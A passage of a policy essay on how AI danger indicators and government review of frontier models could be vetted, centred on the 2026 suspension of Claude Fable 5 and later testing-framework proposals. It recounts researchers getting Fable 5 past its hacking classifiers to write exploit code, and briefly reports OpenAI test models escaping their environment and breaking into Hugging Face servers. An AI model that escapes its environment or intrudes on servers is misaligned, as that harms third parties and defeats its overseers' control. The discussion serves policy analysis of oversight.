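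The order doesn't ask for error rates, outside review or publication. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that it also doesn't require unclassified reports to Congress or give congressional auditors a role. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, used to publish assessments of AI models, but officials told it to stop while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

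### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that block requests for potentially harmful hacking work. Anthropic set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer harmful ones.

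Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, then found a way past the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over the government's secrecy, says that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and that officials had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

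Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that the government provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new frontier model releases.

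The government's account comes mostly from anonymous officials. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, cites one who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", imposed only after officials had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Its organizer, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, feared that American companies would stop building models that help defenders find and fix flaws. A false alarm can weaken defenses, because withdrawing a hacking-capable model also takes it away from the people who protect hospitals and banks.

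On 26 June the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again, on 30 June it lifted the controls, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. According to the Atlantic Council, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and that Mythos 5 would stay with approved US organizations. The two sides negotiated privately, so the terms give other developers little guidance.

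Anthropic also trained a new classifier that, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests. The company gave no figure for the extra false alarms, which makes the miss rate hard to judge. A 99% blocking rate also gives weaker protection if attackers can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which passes 50% at 69 tries. Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch people who persist, and says that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need.

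### An indicator without a threshold

As far as outsiders can tell, the indicator behind the shutdown was the bypass and what Fable 5 produced afterwards. Nobody announced a threshold. In an interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos described the dispute as one over an "undefined standard" for what the classifiers should block.

A threshold triggered by any bypass would flag every model on the market, because every developer's safeguards can fail in narrow ways, as Anthropic had said when it launched the model. A usable threshold has to specify how much more a bypass must give an attacker than other tools already offer, which requires comparing the model with others.

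In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The open letter also argued that other models could match what Amazon had found. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that only the Mythos models could go on to build fully autonomous attacks, and that Amazon didn't claim to have got Fable 5 to do this.

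These results limit how much the Amazon report should have changed anyone's mind. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of danger by the following ratio:

chance of seeing the evidence if the model is unusually dangerous ÷ chance of seeing it if the model is not

The chance that an unusually dangerous model would produce the demonstration is at most 100%. If eight out of eight ordinary models produce it, the true share that would do so is at least 69%, at 95% confidence, because 0.69^8 is about 5%. The ratio of the first chance to the second is therefore at most 1/0.69, or about 1.5. An official who had put the chance that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous at 5% should have raised it to no more than about 7%. Five of the eight models are Anthropic's and two are OpenAI's, so a stricter count would treat the eight as three cases, one per developer. The ratio could then be as high as 2.7,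 which could raise the official's 5% to 12.5%.

Under the cost rule from the first section, even 7% can justify drastic action if the possible loss is more than about 14 times the cost of a shutdown. An official could reasonably believe that of a powerful hacking tool in public hands. At the original 5%, the loss would have to be more than 20 times the cost, which isn't much harder to believe. The case for action was therefore nearly as strong on 9 June, when Anthropic released the model after the US government had helped test its safeguards for weeks.

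The government's better argument is that a failed safeguard on Fable 5 is more worrying than one on GPT-5.5, because Fable 5 has the underlying abilities of Mythos 5. The comparison with other models doesn't address this. A technique that unlocks a minor task might, with more work, unlock a serious one. Officials couldn't rule this out in an afternoon, and if they were right, every day of public access gave attackers more time to develop the technique.

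Anthropic responds that the bypass reached only the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution, and exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. It also says that thousands of hours of testing before launch found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Testers could check the first claim by trying the reported technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do and counting the successes. A few days offline for such a test would have been easy to defend, but nineteen days without a published reason are much harder to justify, particularly since Anthropic had reported a first comparison with other models on the evening of the shutdown.

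Few people could check this. Amazon, Anthropic and the government had the report, and some independent researchers analysed it. Hendrix cites the researchers' conclusion that Amazon had not achieved the worst case, a full jailbreak that produces working attack code. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so the public learned of this favourable finding from Anthropic itself.

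Outsiders also couldn't tell why the government had acted. Stamos suggested that officials may have been worried about cybersecurity and overreacted to something they didn't fully understand, or may have wanted an excuse to punish a company they disliked. There was some basis for the second suspicion, since the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and the two were in litigation. A threshold published beforehand would have helped outsiders tell which explanation was right. As with Anthropic's redactions of METR's report, either a legitimate motive or a self-interested one would have led to withholding the same information.

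Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

The first item would have required the missing comparison before anyone acted. But the proposal sets no score at which a developer must withdraw a model or a government may order the developer to do so.

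### Measured and inferred abilities

Much of the alarm about Fable 5 came from the reputation of the Mythos models. On 11 June, the day before the directive, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished vulnerability discovery (finding a flaw in software) from exploit development (turning a known flaw into an attack).

Epoch AI could measure exploit development fairly well. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (one to five months). Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, and newer, harder tests showed the gap between the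 models.

No unsaturated benchmark existed for vulnerability discovery, so Epoch AI looked at how many serious flaws 21 organizations had recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with both the arrival of Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic provided for Project Glasswing. If the organizations searched that much harder in May, an older model might have found just as many flaws. To separate the effect of the model from that of the credits, someone would have to give an older model the same code and budget.

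The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, got much less from Mythos Preview. Of the five flaws it reported, one was real but minor and four (80%) were false positives. The maintainers did not consider this many false positives. This was reasonable, because other AI tools had already searched the code and left few real flaws to find.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploit development, and that its advance in discovery was uncertain. Treating Fable 5 as an emergency required several further inferences, each supported by weaker evidence than the last.

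| Step in the argument | Public evidence in mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview is unusually good at building exploits | About 15 benchmarks |
| It is also unusually good at finding flaws | Mixed, because spending rose at the same time |
| Mythos 5 is at least as capable | Mainly Anthropic's own tests, such as 36.7% against 29.2% on one benchmark of complete attacks |
| A bypassed Fable 5 is as dangerous as Mythos 5 | None |

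The last step mattered most because Fable 5 was the model the public could use. Officials may have had classified evidence for that step, but they have never said so.

Restricting one model also does less good if attackers can use others, such as a downloadable Chinese model that an American export order doesn't cover. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep such cyber abilities away from malicious users.

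### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

The shutdown affected OpenAI's next release too. At the government's request, the company limited its 26 June launch of GPT-5.6 to a preview for a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

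That article argues that the "voluntary" framework is a licensing system in practice, because no developer could ignore a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The argument is persuasive in the case of GPT-5.6, though OpenAI agreed to the delay and the government never tested its legal power to impose one. The article also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

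On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished. According to Protect Democracy, the official acknowledged that it wasn't classified, but said this "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House met industry partners on 4 August to discuss the framework. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that officials had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cites a Politico report that the framework would cover only the top models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones.

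The public knows the purpose of the framework and roughly which companies it concerns, but not its text. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) lists what outsiders still don't know: what makes a model covered, when the 30 days begin, what happens when they run out, how officials choose the trusted partners, and how a developer can appeal.

Attempts to obtain the framework's text have mostly failed. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or its thresholds. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government had released 132 pages by mid-September, nearly all of them redacted. More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish the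 framework, according to Semafor. In early November the administration declined to produce the key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor a developer has to release a review's results or even say that the review took place. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra, its first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that the process had been "productive". Outsiders can't tell from this whether the government's benchmark agreed with OpenAI's tests. A published comparison would have been valuable because evidence about an AI indicator rarely comes from two teams measuring the same dangerous model.

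Another unknown is whether the framework covers models that attack without being asked to. The order's benchmark measures how well a model can hack, which is different from its tendency to hack unprompted. In July, models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed analyses of the incident on 26 August. Protect Democracy contrasts their openness with the government's, and points out that researchers working on this failure can't know whether the federal review tests for it.

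### Publishing the threshold and hiding the test

Officials have good reasons to keep the benchmark's questions secret. Hickok, though critical of the order, explains that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. If the hacking tasks were published, attackers could also practice on them, and developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, which would contaminate the scores.

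Semafor's columnist offers a more relaxed defence, arguing that the science of testing AI models is so young that the government isn't hiding much of a method. In the columnist's view, the framework mainly gives the government early knowledge of new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This may well be true, and it is a reason to collect the information, but it does little to justify restricting a model under criteria its developer has never seen.

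Critics mostly accept the secret questions but object to the secret threshold. De Mooy gives encryption as an example. For decades, American export-control rules have published limits on encryption key length, in bits, while the government kept its own assessment methods classified. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so a limit in bits sets exactly how strong a product may be before the rules apply, without revealing how the government breaks codes. Rules for computer hardware similarly publish performance limits, and a company could read either rule and know its obligations.

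The comparison is only partly fair. An engineer chooses a key's length before building the product, and a shorter key is weaker. No one chooses a model's hacking ability that precisely, and a model that scores below a limit may still be dangerous if the testers failed to draw out what it can do. Published compute thresholds are closer to a key length, but they measure danger poorly. A public limit on hacking ability would have to describe tasks, such as taking over a well-protected network without human help, and two evaluators might disagree about whether a model had done them.

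Still, this is a reason to word disclosures carefully more than a reason to withhold them. Knowing that the pass mark is 60% helps a developer very little if it hasn't seen the questions. De Mooy proposes publishing the categories of capability, the standard of evidence and the way the NSA director decides, while keeping the detailed tests classified. The Atlantic Council also accepts that some technical details should stay secret, but argues that "a standard no one can see is one no company can plan around". It would also require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the government could suspend a model in public use, and would let emergency orders lapse after 30 days unless officials had new evidence.

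Britain already publishes results for this kind of capability. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. Epoch AI was able to use the institute's other scores in its own index, which made a government's tests part of a public estimate that anyone can criticize.

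The NSA could move partway in the same direction, without revealing any questions, by naming the models already on the market that its benchmark would cover. If the list included GPT-5.5 and several other models in everyday use, outsiders would have a first indication of the false-alarm rate. If it included only Mythos 5, developers would at least know roughly how capable a model has to be before the government takes an interest.

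## Proposals for vetting that keeps pace with AI

Vetting any AI indicator is difficult because models improve while the reviewers work. If the NSA published a list of the models its benchmark covers, for example, the list would be out of date within months. Several proposals from 2026 would speed up the review or let governments and companies act on an indicator while they are still gathering evidence about it.

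### How far models move during a review

METR tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over a review of *t* months. Over 11 weeks (about 2.5 months), the length of METR's investigation of Anthropic, it would grow by a factor of about 1.6.

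The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In a January update, METR (2026) notes that its original tasks gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

| Length of review | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 11 weeks | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 102 times | 11 times |

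Reviewers therefore have to start work on a threshold long before models reach it. Suppose danger begins when a model can do a month (160 hours) of skilled work. In November 2026 the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours. If that doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach 160 hours in about nine months (3.6 × log2(160/27)), and a year-long review started that month would finish about three months too late. If it doubled every seven months, they would take about 18 months, and the review would finish about six months before they reached the threshold.

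The measurement is also imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from five hours to 66. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a difference equal to about 13 months of progress at the faster rate. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not tell how much more it could do. As of January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated how long the others would take.

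Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in real work, which is messier than a test with checkable answers. Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support Naam's claim about the level of ability. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of OpenAI's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their time horizon on that work was far below 27 hours.

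The same figures still show fast growth. In March the agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. At that level of success, the length of tasks they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth between June and October when the standard is 80% success. A threshold on task length would therefore have to specify the kind of task and the success rate. Otherwise, a developer could choose the ones that gave the lowest figure.

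### Qualifying a biomarker

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long vetted indicators called biomarkers, which are measurable signs of what is happening in the body, such as the level of a protein in the blood. Researchers use them to track a disease or detect harm from a drug. Once the FDA qualifies a biomarker, any drug developer may rely on it for the approved purpose without proving its value again. The qualification programme dates from 2007, and Congress put it into law in 2016, according to AgencyIQ, a regulatory news service.

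In the FDA's process, as in the IASPEI procedure for earthquake precursors, whoever wants an indicator accepted has to nominate it and supply the evidence. The nominator first sends a letter of intent, then a qualification plan explaining how it will gather the evidence, and finally a full qualification package with the results. The FDA has to accept each submission before the nominator can send the next.

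The nominator must also state the biomarker's context of use, meaning its exact purpose and the circumstances in which it applies. For example, a protein in urine might qualify as a sign of kidney damage in early trials on healthy volunteers. A developer would need further evidence before using the same protein to choose doses for patients with kidney disease.

AI indicators would benefit from the same approach. The context of use for a compute threshold could be "choosing which models to test", and the evidence for that purpose is fairly good. The European Union also uses its threshold to impose legal duties, and under the FDA's approach that use would need separate evidence.

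The programme has been slow. It had 11 qualified biomarkers and 63 projects in development at the start of 2026 (FDA, 2026), and still had 11 qualified biomarkers at the end of July (Singh Deo, 2026, *FDA Updates DDT Metrics*). AgencyIQ reports that the FDA qualified three of the 11 in November and December 2025, the first since 2018.

Pink Sheet, a trade publication, gives the FDA's targets as three months to review a letter of intent, six for a plan and ten for a full package. These targets are not legally enforceable. Friends of Cancer Research, a nonprofit that analysed the programme's records up to July 2025, found that the median plan review took 14 months. Nominators took a median of 31 months to develop the plan. If AI time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow about 15-fold during the 14-month review and nearly 400-fold during the 31 months of plan development.

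Plans for surrogate endpoints took even longer, with a median of 47 months. A surrogate endpoint is a biomarker that stands in for the outcome patients care about, as tumour size can stand in for survival. Surrogate endpoints are the closest medical equivalent of dangerous-capability tests, which stand in for harms nobody wants to observe directly. Only one of the FDA's 11 biomarkers is a surrogate endpoint.

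Some of the delay is administrative. The FDA has told drug companies that reviews stall when its specialists are busy with other work. More reviewers would help with that, but they would do less to shorten the nominator's 31 months, because any sound study would need some of that time.

The low total also understates how many biomarkers regulators accept. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* explains that companies often win acceptance for a biomarker during the review of a single drug. Most AI developers do something similar when they justify a test for their own next model. This approach is faster, but each company has to make its case again, and other companies may learn nothing from it.

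Pink Sheet reports that the white paper's working group wants a tiered system in which the standard of validation depends on the risk and is adjusted as evidence accumulates. Under such a system for AI, a lightly tested indicator could be enough to order further tests, but blocking a release would require much stronger evidence.

### Three proposals for AI

None of the main AI proposals from 2026 copies the FDA's stages, but each would change who vets indicators and what an alarm does. In January Brundage and colleagues proposed independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. In July came an early warning system modelled on bank regulation, which Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, designed for the models that companies use internally. In August the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published a plan for thresholds on automated AI research by Fist, Khan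 and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*

| | Early warning system | Independent audits | Thresholds for automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes indicators | Mehta offers three; a government coordinator revises the reporting rules | Companies and their auditors | CAISI, after taking public input |
| Who reviews them | The coordinator, with audits by third parties | Accredited auditors, under an oversight body | Companies, chipmakers and outside evaluators comment |
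| What the public sees | A sector-wide index, safety results and incident counts | Summaries or redacted reports | Company data on automated research, given voluntarily |
| What an alarm sets off | Tighter controls, in proportion to the risk | A finding, a recommendation or a new review | Officials consider moving resources to safer work |
| Plan to test the indicators | Exercises | Auditors check that tests are valid | None specified for the thresholds |

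### Buffers borrowed from banking

Banks must hold capital in proportion to the risk of their loans. In Mehta's system, an AI company would meet a similar requirement with safety work: the riskier an internal model, the more testing, outside audits and restrictions on its use. The main measure of risk is effective compute-at-risk:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the model's effective training compute, *A* is its autonomy, and *R* is its reach, or how many users and other systems it could affect. *A* and *R* run from zero to one, where one is the highest level in the industry so far. A model with 10^26 operations of effective compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 4 × 10^25. If its developer sealed it off completely, *R* and the score would fall to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum for *R* in the most capable models.

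Two other metrics adjust the requirement. Cumulative red-team hours counts the time experts have spent attacking the model, giving more weight to independent testers and those with deeper access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as one with the public interface. The alignment robustness score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

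A company could lower its score by choosing favourable values for *A* and *R*. Banks have done the same with their own risk estimates, and regulators now stop those estimates from falling below 72.5% of a standard calculation. Mehta proposes that evaluators assign the factors from standard tables and that companies publish both their own ECAR and the standard one. Two teams would then be much more likely to get the same value.

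Measuring *A* against the industry's best model means that the industry's total ECAR can fall when one model becomes more dangerous. Suppose three companies have equally autonomous models, so each scores one. If one company doubles its model's autonomy, that model still scores one and the other two fall to 0.5. With compute and reach unchanged, total ECAR falls by a third, although the other two models are no safer. Mehta's index of sudden progress relies partly on the growth of this total, so it could fail to reflect the jump in autonomy. The index also includes results from dangerous-capability tests and trends in benchmarks for AI agents, which might show it.

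The government coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could depart from it by giving reasons. Bank regulators treat a common measure of excess credit the same way. The coordinator would also look for patterns that no single company can see, such as a jailbreak technique that works on several companies' models. Specialist groups would handle reports about each kind of threat, using responses agreed in advance.

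Of the three proposals, only Mehta's includes a plan for testing its own measures. Organizers would stage incidents, such as an employee trying to steal a model, record how quickly the coordinator sorted the report and how long the breach lasted, and use the results to adjust the buffers. Such exercises are quick to run, but they mainly test the response. Because every staged incident is designed to represent a real danger, the exercises can't show how often the system would react to a harmless event. If the organizers mixed in harmless incidents without telling the coordinator which they were, they could estimate the coordinator's false-alarm rate in sorting reports, but they still would not learn whether a high ECAR predicts harm.

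Mehta proposes a scheduled review of the reporting rules at least once a year, but METR's measure might grow tenfold between reviews. The proposal therefore includes an emergency procedure for adding new dangers, and the buffers would be calculated over periods of weeks to a few quarters. The result of a dangerous-capability test could lead to tighter controls immediately.

### Audits that expire

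Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks, as companies change their models and the software around them. Under their proposal, auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically if an important assumption stopped being true. For example, an auditor might find that a model can't carry out an attack without internet access. If the company later connected the model to the internet, that finding would lapse.

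This resembles an expiry date for an indicator, but it probably suits AI better than a fixed date would. A one-year limit is too long for a test that the next model saturates in two months, and needlessly short for a description of how a company's safety committee works. The proposal combines occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, new reviews after a release or a serious incident, and continuous automated checks on the systems that change fastest.

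Auditors could define their own measures instead of accepting the company's, which would make it harder for a company to choose only tests it expects to pass. They would have to protect their criteria against gaming and consider whether a test reflects real use. The proposal's design principles don't include measuring how often an indicator is wrong. But an auditor with confidential access to several companies' models could estimate error rates from more cases than any one company has.

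How much confidence an audit deserves depends on what the auditors saw. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. Auditors working at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now even a good audit would leave some of the evidence behind an indicator unchecked.

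Auditors who depend on a company for payment also have a reason to please it. The proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation. This system would take time to set up, but auditors could then vet a new indicator without first negotiating access, which METR had to do at Anthropic.

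### Thresholds for automated research

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stresses that it requests preparation, not an immediate slowdown. Fist and colleagues wrote their plan in response to the letter.

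One proposal is for the Commerce Department's CAISI to draft guidelines that include thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated research. It would consult American and foreign AI companies, chipmakers and evaluators such as METR. If a model or company crossed a threshold, officials would consider ways to move researchers and computing power from automated research to safety work, defences and useful applications. CAISI would try to settle the thresholds before they were needed, whereas the EU's scientific panel can currently raise an alert about a model without any agreed threshold.

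The plan deliberately does not commit anyone to act, and Fist and colleagues consider the planning itself more valuable than the exact guidelines. A false alarm would therefore lead only to some unnecessary meetings. But even a real alarm might lead only to meetings, because officials would still have to agree on a response while the research continued.

The proposal's illustrative thresholds include a given rate of capability improvement, an efficient AI-made method for breaking a major encryption system, and a set amount of harm from incidents of misaligned behaviour. The recommendation calls for careful analysis but gives no method for CAISI to test a threshold.

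Their own evidence shows why the first example would need testing. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its models had recently begun improving faster, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speedup as of August. An alarm based on the rate of improvement could have gone off under one index but not the other. CAISI would need to choose an index in advance and explain the choice, or officials could later pick whichever supported the decision they wanted.

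The plan would give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Money alone would not let it resume publishing its assessments.

### Evidence that arrives sooner

Findings can be published faster even when tests can't be run faster. In October 2025, the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began issuing shorter updates between its yearly editions. Officials can learn from such updates, months before the next full report, that a benchmark has become saturated, but the updates don't measure any indicator's error rate.

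OpenAI wants developers to be required to publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, in November 2026 the company also published the trend in its models' perplexity after pretraining, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed the trend as a measure for pacing AI. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Developers can calculate it precisely, but it would be comparable across companies only if they all used the same text. It also leaves out improvements from later reinforcement learning, which were large in DeepSeek's case.

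Forecasters can help vet indicators before any outcome is available. In a pilot that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters considered hypothetical test results. They estimated how likely rapid acceleration from automated research would be given each result, and what effects on society might follow.

Suppose the forecasters surveyed put the chance of rapid acceleration at 40% after a high score and 10% after a low one. They would be treating the test as informative. If the two figures were 21% and 19%, they would see little reason to attach a threshold to the test, however much it cost to build. The survey takes far less time than waiting for an acceleration, and it makes the hypothesis behind an indicator explicit. It can't show that the forecasters are right, but anyone can score their forecasts if one of the imagined results occurs.

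### Acting before validation

Some people think waiting for a proven indicator would be a serious mistake. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop when it matters most. Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI, thinks an out-of-control group of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as next year. On this view, demanding measured error rates means demanding examples of the disaster. Mehta adds that a central bank can lend money to stop a financial panic, but nobody has an equivalent remedy once a misaligned system has spread.

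Others worry that officials could misuse an untested trigger. Mehta warns that a safety coordinator could use its powers to spy on companies' capabilities, demand backdoors or punish companies that fall out of political favour. Fist and colleagues require that any policy not create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they write that they are not sure pacing AI would be worth the downsides. False alarms from an untested trigger would also make companies and voters less willing to accept the next halt.

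The best reply to the fear of misuse is that measuring an indicator's error rates would do little to prevent it. Outsiders could not judge the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, and a well-tested standard would not have helped them if it had been kept secret. Published rules, a right of appeal and a limited term do more to prevent arbitrary use, and legislators can provide all three before anyone has validated the indicator. Mehta proposes court review, strict limits on how officials may use companies' data, and sunset clauses that would end the whole system unless legislators renewed it.

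The best reply to the fear that vetting will delay action is that an untested trigger can miss dangers as well as exaggerate them. A company whose model stays below an untested threshold may treat the result as evidence of safety and relax its other precautions. People who want to act early tend to assume instead that a crude indicator will err on the side of caution. Mehta acknowledges the objection that the early warning system's ratios and buffers could give false assurance, and answers that the pilot exercises would calibrate the measures or show that they don't work. Testing also doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe, because a developer can check within months whether a test that is easy to run predicts the result of a harder one.

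How much vetting to demand depends on what might happen in the meantime. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an alarm is real, that a precaution would cost 1 unit and prevent the harm, and that the harm would cost 100. Taking the precaution now costs 1. The alternative is a year-long review that settles whether the danger is real. If it is, let *q* be the chance that the harm occurs before the review ends. The average loss from waiting is then:

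0.05 × [100*q* + (1 − *q*)]

This is less than 1 only if *q* is below about 19%. For an equally effective precaution with a burden of 0.1, waiting is better only if *q* is below about 2%. Less burdensome precautions therefore need much less vetting, although they usually prevent less harm. In both cases, waiting is worth less if the review might not settle the question.

Christiano's forecast implies a fairly high *q* for a year-long review. Naam's data on slower progress in real work would suggest a lower *q*. Christiano and Naam could therefore disagree about whether to wait even if they agreed on every cost in the example.
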